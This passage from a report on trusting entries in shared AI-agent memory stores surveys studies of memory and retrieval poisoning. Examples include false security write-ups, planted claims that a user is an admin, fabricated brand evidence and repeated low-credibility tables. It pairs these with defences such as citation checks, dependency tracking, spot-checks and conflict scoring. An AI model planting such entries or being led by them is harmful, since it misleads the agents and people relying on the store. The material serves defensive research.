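If testing an entry takes six seconds, only an extreme opinion of the contributor would change what the reader does. If it takes three minutes, the reader needs a fairly good estimate of the contributor's reliability to decide whether to ignore the entry, test it or act on it.

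To catch a false entry, an agent or a human reviewer in cq also needs access to evidence that could refute it. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, gave AI security agents false write-ups about hacking exercises and real software flaws. The agents tended to reject a false claim if the code in front of them contradicted it. If only general knowledge could refute the claim, the result depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted. Both models accepted claims about outside components that they could not inspect. Telling agents to verify what they read helped where contrary evidence existed, but much less where it was sparse, as with newly discovered flaws.

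### GitHub Copilot's memory

Claims about a program's own code are the easiest to check, because the reader has the code. GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, built the memory of its Copilot agents on this fact, as it described in the January 2026 blog post *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*. One agent writes code, another reviews it, and a third works from the command line. All three share one memory store for each repository, which is a project's collection of code.

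Every entry cites the lines of code that support it. In GitHub's example, the reviewing agent notices that version number v2.1.4 appears in a client program, a server program and the documentation. It stores the claim that the three must match, with the file and line number of each. Before another agent uses the entry, it looks up those lines in the current version of the code. If the code contradicts the entry or the lines no longer exist, the system's instructions encourage the agent to store a corrected version. The check takes a few quick read operations, and GitHub measured no significant delay.

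GitHub chose this design over a service that would clean up the store in the background. Such a service would have to track every branch (a parallel version of the code), including the many that programmers abandon. A check at the time of use only has to test the entry against the branch the agent is working on.

Copilot also limits what enters its store and how long it stays. It creates entries about a repository only in response to actions by people with permission to change the repository's code. According to GitHub's current documentation, it deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days, and a successful check and use can restart that period. Agents can also vote on entries, as in cq. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, an agent can upvote an entry it has verified, or downvote an outdated one and store a replacement.

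The permission rule works like a provenance cap that shuts strangers out, but laundering may still be possible. Copilot can learn from pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that the project never accepted. If someone with permission asks Copilot to review a stranger's pull request, the stranger's code could shape an entry. GitHub relies on the citation check to make such an entry harmless, since the current code will not support it.

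GitHub measured the benefit by giving some users agents with memory and others agents without it. Developers merged 90 percent of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83 percent without. Feedback on the reviewing agent's comments was positive 77 percent of the time with memory and 75 percent without. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.00001), though the second is small. These tests compared memory with no memory, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from checking citations.

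### False entries with plausible support

GitHub also planted false entries that contradicted the code, and the agents caught and corrected them in every test case. But these entries cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines, so the agents could detect them just by looking up the citations. The test did not cover false claims whose citations seem to support them. GitHub nevertheless promised, in the March 2026 announcement *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, that "stale or inaccurate context is never used".

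An accurate citation can still fail to support everything in an entry. The three lines cited in GitHub's example show that the version numbers match, but not that they have to. A poisoner could cite a real line that turns off a security check in a test program and claim that the project turns it off everywhere.

The value of passing a check depends on what share of false entries would also pass. If true entries always pass and a share m of false ones do, passing multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1 / m. When 5 percent of false entries pass, a claim with an even chance of being true rises to a probability of 0.95. If a poisoner writes false entries that pass the same check 80 percent of the time, the probability rises only to 0.56, and the reader still has to rely mainly on judging the source.

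Agents seem to struggle with false claims that appear well supported. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, a filter based on A-MemGuard admitted most false claims that came with supporting documents. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten AI models that searched the web for product advice. They added 770 pages promoting invented brands to about 72,000 real ones, in three versions. The first version only asserted the false claim, the second worked it into an ordinary guide or review, and the third added ratings, certificates and reports that appeared to confirm it. The agents became worse at recognizing bad evidence as the apparent support improved. A prompt urging caution made them seek independent evidence more often, but it rarely led agents that had already accepted an invented brand to drop it.

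### Entries whose support fails elsewhere

An entry can also become false without any change to the text or code it cites. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software library that passed its security check because a model it uses had passed, and the model had passed because its signing key was valid. When someone later revokes the key, the warning mentions only the key, so an agent that retrieves the library's entry sees a pass and no sign that it is no longer valid.

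In simulated histories of this kind, agents with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62 percent of the items whose failure lay further up the chain, even though every record behind those decisions had been true when written. When the memory's writer and reader could see the whole store, the agents still published 25 percent of them.

Tether, Wang and colleagues' remedy, records what each result depends on when an agent writes it, while that information is still available. Before serving an entry, Tether follows these links through the whole store. If anything the result depends on has failed or has a newer version, Tether withdraws the pass and the agent must check again. Agents with Tether published 0.3 percent of the affected items and made 37 percent fewer checks than agents that checked everything. Cancelling every stored result after any failure was equally safe, but took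 32 percent more checks than Tether.

The method depends on complete links. When users mentioned the dependencies in a different conversation from the results, the unsafe share rose to between 9 and 22 percent. Complete links would be even harder to get in a public store, because contributors would have to declare what their claims depend on.

### Choosing what to check

Readers who can check only a few entries may choose the wrong ones. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories and let them look up the original records behind two. According to one memory, a discount had failed and nobody should use it again, but a newer record had withdrawn this ban. In the main experiment, with six models, agents looked up the ban's record in 20 percent of cases, compared with the 33 percent expected from choosing two memories at random.

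As a result, 77 percent of decisions followed the outdated ban. When Nakayashiki redirected one of the two lookups to the ban's record, decisions consistent with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Agents therefore used the correction when they saw it, but seldom looked for it. Showing the date of each memory's latest record did not materially change what they looked up. A one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that limit a possible action raised correct decisions by 89 percentage points in a similar store. That instruction suited a store where an outdated limit was the main danger. A more general instruction would be to first check the entries that would change the decision if they were false.

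### Spot-checking contributors

Random checks can show which contributors to trust, even when checking every entry is impractical. The best-known method comes from volunteer computing, in which people lend their computers to large projects such as SETI@home, a search for signals from extraterrestrials. A saboteur can send back false results, and repeating all the work to catch them at least doubles the computation. Sarmenta proposed mixing in some tasks whose answers are already known or can be checked, first in *Volunteer Computing* (2001) and then in a journal article, *Sabotage-tolerance mechanisms for volunteer computing systems* (2002).

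If a share q of all tasks are checks, the total work grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − q), or 1.11 for q = 0.1. A volunteer who fails one check loses credit for everything they have submitted, and the project bans them. Suppose that at most a fraction f of volunteers are saboteurs, each of whom falsifies a constant share s of their results. A saboteur survives k checks with probability (1 − s)^k, so one who cheats often is soon caught and one who cheats rarely does little harm. Sarmenta calculated the most damaging choice of s and obtained a minimum credibility, meaning the probability that a surviving volunteer's result is correct:

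credibility = 1 − f / ((1 − f) × k × e),

where e is about 2.718. With f = 0.2, a volunteer who has passed six checks has a credibility of at least 1 − 0.2 / (0.8 × 6 × 2.718) = 0.985. If saboteurs can return under new names, bans are useless, and Sarmenta uses the more cautious estimate 1 − f / k, which gives 0.967. Reaching 0.99 takes ten passed checks with bans and twenty without.

The project accepts a result once its credibility reaches a chosen threshold, and otherwise gives the task to another volunteer. If two independent volunteers, each with a credibility of 0.967, agree on a result, the odds that it is correct are 29 × 29 to 1, which is a credibility of 0.999. This is the log-odds formula again, with the weights taken from random checks. In simulations where 20 percent of volunteers were saboteurs, combining voting with random checks reached an error rate of one in a million with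 about three times the original work, while voting alone would have needed 32 times.

A variant that takes less work treats agreement with the majority as a passed check. Watanabe, Funabiki and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling and Performance Evaluation of Colluding Attack in Volunteer Computing Systems*, simulated it with saboteurs, up to 35 percent of participants, who all gave the same false answers. The error rate stayed below the 5 percent target. The saboteurs won some votes but lost others, after which the project banned them and discarded their results. This protection requires an honest majority overall, which is not a safe assumption for a store with free accounts.

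Sarmenta's formula gives contributors to a knowledge base too much credit because it assumes that honest volunteers are always right. Honest contributors make mistakes, and the Beta mean for a record of six out of six is only 0.88. Because of such mistakes, an operator should recheck a contributor's earlier entries after one failed check rather than discard them all. The formula also assumes that a contributor cheats at a constant rate. Jia Tan's years of sound work on XZ Utils would have met that assumption until the attack began.

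Random checks are also weak against a poisoner with a single target. At q = 0.1, the most damaging strategy gets fewer than four false results past the checks on average, however much work the saboteur does. That is negligible among thousands of calculations, but a poisoner may need only one false entry about where to send a payment. That entry has a 90 percent chance of going unchecked. A store should therefore check every entry that could cause serious harm and check the rest at random.

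### The Conflict Resolution Tracer

Sometimes two entries contradict each other and nobody can test either. Many shared memories simply keep the newest. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a system, the Conflict Resolution Tracer, that scores both claims by fixed rules, without a language model. By default, the score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

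score = (recency + verified evidence + past trust) / 3.

Recency halves every 24 hours. The evidence number is a base value for the type of evidence the software has verified, multiplied by the evidence's relevance. The base value is 0.90 for a database record, 0.85 for a tool's output, 0.75 for a reference to a document, and 0.30 for an agent's bare claim. Past trust is the share of the agent's earlier claims on the same subject that outside checks found correct. It starts at 0.5 and drifts back toward 0.5 when the agent is inactive.

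The Tracer stores the confidence an agent reports in its own claim but never uses it in the score, so a poisoner gains nothing by claiming to be certain. If the two claims' scores differ by less than 0.05, the Tracer abstains, keeps the existing claim active, and stores the new one as an alternative. When it does choose, it archives the losing claim instead of deleting it.

Because the score is an average, freshness can make up for poor evidence. For example, if both entries are fully relevant, a day-old database record from an agent with a trust of 0.6 scores (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.67, while a new bare claim from an agent with no history scores (1 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.60. When the record is three days old, it scores 0.54, so a new claim like this replaces it. A provenance cap would prevent this, because it takes the lower of two numbers instead of their average. For facts that rarely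 change, a much longer half-life would reduce the problem.

Jlassi and colleagues compared the Tracer with a rule that keeps the newest claim, using three sets of conflicts: an artificial agent memory, questions answered from conflicting web sources, and rumors on Twitter. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system decides instead of abstaining. A wrong overwrite occurs when the system chooses a false claim although the correct one was available. All figures are percentages.

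| Test and policy | Coverage | Correct, of decided cases | Wrong overwrites, of decided cases | Correct, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial memory, Tracer | 57.7 | 69.2 | 12.7 | 39.9 |
| Artificial memory, newest claim | 96.6 | 58.8 | 23.3 | 56.8 |
| Web questions, Tracer | 20.6 | 42.2 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| Web questions, newest claim | 89.5 | 38.4 | 12.2 | 34.3 |
| Rumors, Tracer | 73.7 | 17.7 | not measurable | 13.0 |
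| Rumors, newest claim | 100 | 16.0 | not measurable | 16.0 |

The fall in wrong overwrites was statistically significant on both tests that could measure it. The gain in accuracy among decided cases was significant only on the artificial memory. Chance could easily explain the gains on the web questions (p = 0.48) and the rumors (p = 0.20).

Whether the lower coverage is worth it depends on how much harm a mistake does. On the 3,456 artificial cases, the Tracer made 523 fewer wrong overwrites than the newest-claim rule, but also about 583 fewer correct decisions. Considering only these two differences, abstaining is better if a wrong overwrite does at least 1.1 times as much harm as a correct decision does good. For the Stripe reader, whose ratio is nine to one, the Tracer is clearly better.

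Much of the benefit on this test came from judging the source. A version that used only past trust had a wrong-overwrite rate of 13.3 percent, close to the full score's 12.7 percent, at slightly lower coverage. A version that used only the type of evidence had a rate of 24.2 percent, no better than keeping the newest claim. The trust scores were calculated from separate cases with known answers, so people running a store would first have to check enough entries to calculate their own.

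### Answering when both claims remain

Readers can still answer a question when a store cannot resolve a conflict between two claims. The instructions for judging evidence in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) tell a model to abstain if the documents cannot answer the question, but to give an answer that acknowledges the conflict if they only disagree. A reader can do this only if the store shows both claims, so the Tracer's pending alternative should appear beside the active claim. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, readers who saw a true claim next to a false one asserted the false one much less often.

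Weighing the two claims requires an estimate of how often each kind of source is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) applies this to conflicts between a retrieved text and what a language model already believes. Most methods always favor the same side. The paper proposes starting from how often retrieved texts are right in the setting where the model works, then adjusting for evidence about the particular case. Suppose the store has been right in 80 percent of past conflicts, which gives odds of 4 to 1. If the entry has a feature that is three times as common among false entries as among true ones, the odds fall to 4 to 3 and the confidence to 0.57. In a setting where the store has been right in only 30 percent of conflicts, the confidence in the same entry would be 0.13, and always trusting the store would usually be wrong.

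When the evidence doesn't settle which of two conflicting entries is right, a reader can still choose between them by working out how confident they need to be to act on one. Suppose one entry gives a service's timeout as 5 seconds and another as 15. If setting 15 unnecessarily wastes 1 minute and setting 5 wrongly wastes 10, the reader should choose 15 unless their confidence in the 5-second entry exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91.

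## Whether readers act on a discount

Discounting an entry assumes that readers will use the confidence the store gives them. But a person or a language model may act on the entry's text alone, even when a source or a score appears beside it. The software that stores the entry may also remove signs of doubt before anyone reads it.

### Memories that lose their doubt

Many memory products for AI agents use a language model to turn conversations into short, standalone facts. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two of them, Mem0 and LangMem. Kwon planted a casual remark that a user called Alice had recently become an admin, although her real access level was "viewer", the lowest. In one version, the remark came in the middle of a complaint about a broken coffee machine, and Mem0 stored it as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." In all ten trials, both products dropped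 any sign that the claim was only something a user had said, while a store that kept each message word for word never did.

Kwon calls the planted remarks hedged, but none contained a word such as "probably", so the ten trials show a loss of attribution, not of doubt. A smaller test of a third product, Zep, used explicitly hedged remarks about twelve people. Zep turned "rumor has it" into a plain statement for 11 of the twelve, but never did so with "probably".

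Rewriting can cause harm without an attacker. In another test, Alice had actually been an admin but had since lost that access. Mem0 and LangMem both updated their records when the same conversation mentioned the change, and an agent that relied on those records made no mistakes. When the change happened elsewhere, both kept the old promotion as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69 percent of requests with Mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem.

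### Confident wording and source labels

Kwon also put the false claim about Alice directly into the instructions of access-control agents, in seven wordings. The agents could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it to a person. The table gives the percentage of 72 requests that each model wrongly granted. An agent that fully accepted the false claim would wrongly grant 81% of them.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
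|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Plain, "a user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Plain, from the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "A user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kwon concludes that the agents respond to confident wording rather than to the source. The evidence about wording is strong, at least in this task, but the evidence about sources is weaker. The plain statement already produced the maximum score, so an official-sounding source could not raise it. Attributing the claim to an ordinary user was a more informative test, and it made a large difference only with Haiku.

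Some hedges had little effect. "Alice is reportedly an admin" had the same effect as a plain statement on four of the five models. The weak evidence came up in Sonnet's explanations in 18 of 19 such cases, but Sonnet still granted the requests. It never came up in explanations from GPT-4o mini or Llama. The newer GPT-5.4 did much better, wrongly granting an average of 5 percent of requests across three kinds of hearsay, including "reportedly".

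An "unverified" label beside a plain statement was less effective than a hedge within the statement. After Mem0 stored the planted remark, agents wrongly granted 72 percent of requests without the label and 28 to 52 percent with it. In a separate test, the label had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen.

A stronger instruction described the memory as unreliable and told agents to escalate any decision that depended on it. This eliminated wrong grants, but all five models also escalated every request when the memory was correct. They were following the instruction, since the memory was their only information about Alice's access level.

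Kwon solved this problem by giving the agents a second source, a staff directory that was described as authoritative and listed Alice's real access level. The three models tested then decided every request correctly without escalating any. They could evidently use information about sources when two sources disagreed, a case the seven wordings had not tested.

The scenarios are artificial, and the directory was always right. Kwon ran the models at a setting that makes their answers nearly deterministic, so the percentages apply to a few dozen constructed requests and don't estimate how often deployed agents fail. The effect of wording varied by task. When agents had to approve expenses from a budget, "probably" reduced Sonnet's wrong approvals only from 38 to 33 percent, but "never reconciled" reduced them to zero.

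### How strongly models respond to a stated reliability

If a store tells a model that a contributor is right 60 percent of the time, the model should adjust its answer by a definite amount. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured this adjustment on multiple-choice questions with four options. Suppose a source names the right option with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. The source's choice should then change the log-odds of that option by

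ln(3r / (1 − r)).

The correct shift in log-odds toward the suggested option is zero when the source's stated accuracy r is 0.25, the accuracy of guessing, and negative below that. Raising r from 0.05 to 0.95 should add 5.89 to the log-odds. It added 1.46 (25 percent of the correct amount) with Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 (7 percent) with Gemma 4 E2B. Both models also moved toward the suggested option when told that the source was guessing or even always wrong.

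Absurd sources also swayed the two models. "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" raised the log-odds of that option by at least 2 on average, multiplying the odds by more than seven. Attributing the suggestion to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model still raised the log-odds by about 0.44. Both models are very small, chosen because the experiment needed hundreds of answers to each question. The figures therefore probably overstate the problem in leading models.

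A store may instead state how much evidence supports an entry, such as the number of confirmations. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, tested whether models use such numbers in *Same Answer, Different Future*. Nine models saw 64 tosses of a coin, either as the full sequence or as a summary of the counts, and then saw 16 new tosses. From the change in each model's estimate, the researchers calculated how much weight it had given the old evidence, measured in tosses. The correct weight is 64. The results ranged from 20 to 53 for the full sequence and from 9 to 151 for the summary, and larger models came no closer to 64.

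Suppose half of the 64 tosses were heads and 12 of the 16 new ones are. The estimated chance of heads should rise from 0.50 to 0.55. A reader who treated the summary as 9 tosses would raise it to 0.65, and one who treated it as 151 would raise it only to 0.52. In a knowledge base, the first reader would drop a well-supported entry after a few contrary reports, and the second would keep an outdated one too long.

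Models did much better when they reasoned in writing before answering. Three of them wrote out the old and new counts and added them, and gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they saw a summary or the full sequence. Among the leading commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73 percent of the weight it gave the full sequence. It is still safer for a store's software to combine the counts and give the model the result.

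### Sources against repetition and majorities

When entries conflict, their sources affect models' answers. In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained models to take credibility information into account when writing answers. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested which sources models favor without such training. It gave 13 open-weight models pairs of contradictory tables about fictional people, places and products, attributed to invented sources. The models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

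Repetition alone reversed this order. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media user's table twice and a government agency's once, every model favored the social media user. The repetition changed the models' preference by about 30 percentage points on average, although it added no new source. Attributing the two copies to different users changed it by 34 points, but naming both users as sources of a single table changed it by only 6, and the models still favored the government. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and much less to the number of supporters. A store can avoid much of this effect by merging copies into one entry that lists its supporters.

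Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original order of preference among sources. Additional training worked better. In one comparison using Gemma 3 4B, the training reduced the effect of repetition by 79 percent and kept 73 percent of the model's original preference for the government source.

Models can also give up a correct answer when others disagree. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions, showed them answers from six simulated peers, and asked again. The models abandoned 15.6 percent of their correct answers when the peers were split and 62.9 percent when all six gave the same wrong answer. Six correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7 to 51.5 percent. The effect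 may be smaller partly because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder. Giving one peer in a split group a title such as "research director" added only 5 percentage points to the share of correct answers that the models abandoned.

Larger models seem to depend less on how many peers support an answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested models with seven peers and varied how many opposed the wrong answer. Models with at least 27 billion parameters followed the wrong answer 7.1 percent of the time when no peer opposed it and 1.3 percent when three did. Models with up to 4 billion parameters followed it 28 percent of the time with no opponents and still 25 percent with two. Their rate fell to 3.5 percent only with four opponents, a majority of the seven peers.

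Small models also tend to ignore a peer's record. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave two 3-billion-parameter models the last five answers of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. After training the models on such cases, they reversed the peers' roles in the final question, so a model that relied on the records would follow the peer that was now wrong. But when the peers explained their answers, accuracy changed by no more than about 5 percentage points, so the models had mostly been judging the current answers.

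To fix this, Zhou and colleagues split the task in two. The model first reads only the history and writes a short assessment of each peer. It then answers the new question with that assessment in place of the raw history. Without any training, this raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on a set of programming questions from 50 to 76 percent when the peers gave only their answers. *Σ-Mem* (2026) applies a similar idea to storage by keeping the record of which agents were right on which tasks separate from the memory of what they said.

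Asking a model how much it trusts a source is a poor way to predict its decisions. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the answer contradicted the preference they had shown when resolving conflicts. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated statements labeled as their own 0.1 points higher on a seven-point reliability scale, but they corrected every wrong answer, whether it was labeled as their own or another's. Having a model assess its documents before answering may not help much. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), this raised a model's score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, from 85.03 to 85.19.

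### How much people discount advice

Psychologists have a simple measure of how far people act on someone else's claim. A participant estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise their own. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone first guesses that a service takes 10 seconds to respond, reads an entry that gives 20, and settles on 14, the weight is 0.4. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they fully adopt it.

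Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39. If two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight is 0.5. The true average may be even lower, because the published studies showed signs of bias toward high values.

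Yaniv and Kleinberger described this tendency in 2000 as egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger also argued that people care more about the risk of bad advice than the benefit of good advice, so they treat an average adviser much like a bad one. Consistent with this, participants in the meta-analysis gave a weight of 0.32 to advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 0.37 to those described neutrally, and 0.48 to those whose descriptions suggested high quality. The actual accuracy of the advice did not independently predict how much weight people gave it.

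Whether these weights hurt accuracy depends on how accurate the adviser is. The table assumes independent errors and sets the expected squared error of a person working alone at 1. The advisers' error variances are illustrative, but the weights people gave come from Bailey and colleagues.

| Adviser's error variance | Best weight | Error at best weight | Weight people gave | Error at that weight |
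|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (high quality) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 1 (neutral) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 4 (low quality) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.87 |

Underweighting an equally good adviser adds almost no error, but underweighting a much better one adds a lot. An entry that pools many people's observations can easily be much better than a single reader's estimate. If it averages ten independent estimates, each as good as the reader's own, a weight of 0.48 leaves more than three times the squared error of the best weight, 0.91. People give the poor adviser too much weight. Their main mistake in this example is varying the weight too little, which Guo and colleagues also found in small language models.

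An average weight of 0.39 could mean that each person moved 39 percent of the way toward the advice, or that 39 percent of people adopted it outright and the rest ignored it. If the advisers were as accurate as the people they advised, moving partway would cut squared error nearly in half, whereas adopting the advice outright or ignoring it would bring no gain over working alone.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, adapted the measure to six language models. Each model read a workplace conversation in which one source disagreed with the others. The weight was 0 if the model followed the others and 1 if it adopted the dissenter's figure. In some versions, the dissenter described a plausible method but reported impossible statistics, such as a margin of error dozens of times too small for the sample. These statistics added about 74 percent as much influence as valid ones.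 Claude Opus 4.5 gave the dissenter a weight of 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones, although it identified the impossible margin every time it reviewed that claim alone.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that telling models to check the numbers makes them more skeptical in general instead of improving their judgment, but in their results Opus did become more selective. When told to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, Opus reduced its weight on the impossible statistics to 0.43 and its weight on the valid ones only to 0.63. Some other models did not become more selective.

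### Ranking, wording or a rule outside the model

A store can apply its discount through how it ranks entries, how it words them, or software that controls what an agent may do. Ranking doesn't rely on the reader to interpret a score. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon apply their discount after the search, so it needs no change to the language model. But once a doubtful entry reaches the reader, its rank may no longer matter. Readers in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark asserted a lone false entry almost every time, and that entry would have ranked first even with a steep discount. Ranking therefore needs a minimum score, below which the store returns nothing or adds a warning.

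For entries above that minimum, the claim itself should express the doubt. "An unconfirmed report says that Alice may be an admin" is likely to work better than "Alice is an admin" with an "unverified" label. The store should base this wording on its own score for the entry rather than the entry's tone, because a poisoner will write confidently. It should also keep the score in a separate field that no model rewrites, and regenerate the wording at each retrieval.

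Telling the rewriting model to preserve doubt helps when contributors are honest. In Kwon's test, such an instruction reduced wrong grants based on hearsay from 45 to 10 percent, and agents still acted on claims that the original speaker had made with confidence. But wording is imprecise. When the wording included "probably", Sonnet granted no requests and GPT-4o mini granted 40 percent, so a store cannot rely on wording to convey the difference between a confidence of 0.7 and one of 0.9.

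Where a mistake would be serious, ordinary software should enforce the threshold. It can block a payment until a second, independent source confirms the account number, even if the agent finds the entry convincing. The rule must also cover summaries that an agent wrote from a doubtful entry.

Operators can test whether a discount works by giving an agent the same entry several times and changing only its source or score. If the agent makes the same decisions when a contributor's reliability score falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the score doesn't affect that agent, and the operator should apply the discount through the ranking or a rule instead.

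## Wikipedia: the effects of trusting newcomers less

Wikipedia has long trusted some contributors less than others, mainly newcomers and people who edit without an account. Each edit corresponds to an entry in a shared knowledge base. Because Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit and its author, researchers have been able to measure the benefits and drawbacks of this distrust. Bayer (2021), reviewing research for *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, notes that few websites let visitors without an account change widely read pages, and that critics have begun to question the practice.

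Wikipedia's volunteers control quality mostly by reverting pages to earlier versions. Software estimates how likely each edit is to be damaging, which helps them decide which edits to check. Some language editions hold back edits from untrusted users until a reviewer approves them, and some other wikis (websites that their visitors can edit) refuse edits from anyone without an account.

English Wikipedia also discounts some of the publications its editors cite. It keeps a list of deprecated sources, which editors should generally avoid because of their poor record. The best-known example is the British tabloid *Daily Mail*, which editors voted to exclude in 2017. The software warns anyone who tries to cite a deprecated source, but editors may still use one in a few cases, such as for statements about the publication itself.

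### Stricter rejection and the loss of newcomers

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia grew rapidly until 2007 and then began to fall. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration Community*, Halfaker and colleagues (2013) blamed the quality controls the community had introduced to cope with its growth. They found that the share of newcomers who meant well had stayed about the same, but established editors were rejecting more of their early work. Newcomers whose work was rejected were less likely to stay. Software tools that let a volunteer reject an edit in seconds, without discussion, made rejection more common. The community's written rules had also become hard to change, especially for newcomers.

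The University of Minnesota's press release *Wikipedia inadvertently causing its own decline in participation* (2013) presented these changes as the cause of the decline, but the evidence doesn't establish that. People whose first edits are poor may also be less committed and might have left anyway. The Signpost (2020) points out that other wikis have also risen and declined, many of them later. English Wikipedia might therefore have lost editors even under gentler rules. Successful wikis may also generally become less open as they grow, in which case Halfaker and colleagues described one instance of a common process.

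### Requiring an account

Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, came closer to establishing causation. They studied 136 wikis that began to require accounts, all on Fandom, which hosts wikis about subjects such as games and television series. Each change was a natural experiment because the researchers could compare the same wiki before and after it.

The requirement deterred bad edits, but according to a summary by the Community Data Science Collective, the researchers' own group, it caused a much larger fall in good ones. *Value of IP Editing*, a Wikimedia research page, reports that good contributions fell by 20 to 40 percent in an earlier analysis of about 140 of these wikis.

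A rule that restricts newcomers can stop more good edits than bad ones, even if it deters vandals more strongly, because there are more good edits to lose. Suppose people without accounts make 1,000 edits a month, of which 250 are bad. If a new rule stops 60 percent of the bad edits and only 30 percent of the good ones, the wiki avoids 150 bad edits and loses 225 good ones. The rule is worthwhile only if a bad edit does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a good edit does good. This is far from certain on a wiki where anyone can undo vandalism with a click.

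Part of the loss came from people who already had accounts, though the rule did not directly affect them. Hill and Shaw suggest that the often poor contributions of people without accounts had been prompting these members to edit. For example, a member who opens a page to repair a clumsy addition may go on to improve the rest of it. Counting only the blocked edits would miss this loss.

Merely asking people to register can also reduce contributions. *Value of IP Editing* describes an experiment in which people were asked to create an account before editing but could decline. This brought in three times as many registrations as asking after the edit, but overall productivity fell by 25 percent because fewer people finished their edits. Making it clearer that people could continue without an account reduced the loss to 15 percent.

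The Fandom wikis chose when to require accounts, which complicates the comparison. If some did so during a wave of vandalism, the number of bad edits would probably have fallen anyway. The comparison would then overstate the rule's benefit, which would strengthen the case against the rule. But a false statement does less harm on a hobby wiki than on a site with medical or legal information, so hobby wikis might reasonably accept more bad edits.

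### Editors who connect through Tor

Wikipedia has tried since at least 2005 to block edits made through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Administrators associate such services with vandalism and spam. The block had gaps, and thousands of edits got through. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (Tran et al., 2019) compared these edits with those by other people without accounts and with the first edits of registered users.

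Other editors reverted Tor users' edits more often, and Tor users more often reverted other people's work. Otherwise, their contributions were similar in quality to those of both comparison groups. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) examined Tor users' activity in detail and sorted it into seven broad categories. Many contributions met Wikipedia's normal expectations.

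The people who got past the block may differ from those it stopped, for example by being more determined to vandalize or to contribute, so the comparison does not show exactly what Wikipedia would receive if it lifted the block. Still, Wikipedia was refusing a group whose work resembled that of newcomers it accepted.

### Review before publication

Some Wikipedias use software called FlaggedRevs to delay the publication of edits by untrusted users. People without accounts are always untrusted. Registered users become trusted after enough activity, which on German Wikipedia means at least 300 edits, 30 of them with comments. When an untrusted user changes an article, the edit joins a queue and readers continue to see the last approved version. A volunteer reviewer can publish the edit, with or without improvements, or revert it.

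In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied 17 language editions for the 12 months before and after each one introduced FlaggedRevs. They estimated the immediate change in several monthly totals, allowing for each edition's earlier trend. They measured each change against that edition's typical month-to-month variation (in standard deviations) so that small and large editions counted equally.

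| Immediate change, in standard deviations | No account | First-time registered | Returning registered | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that readers saw before a revert | −1.78 | −1.76 | −0.35 | −1.27 |
| All reverted edits | −0.54 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits reverted | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.22 | −0.33 |
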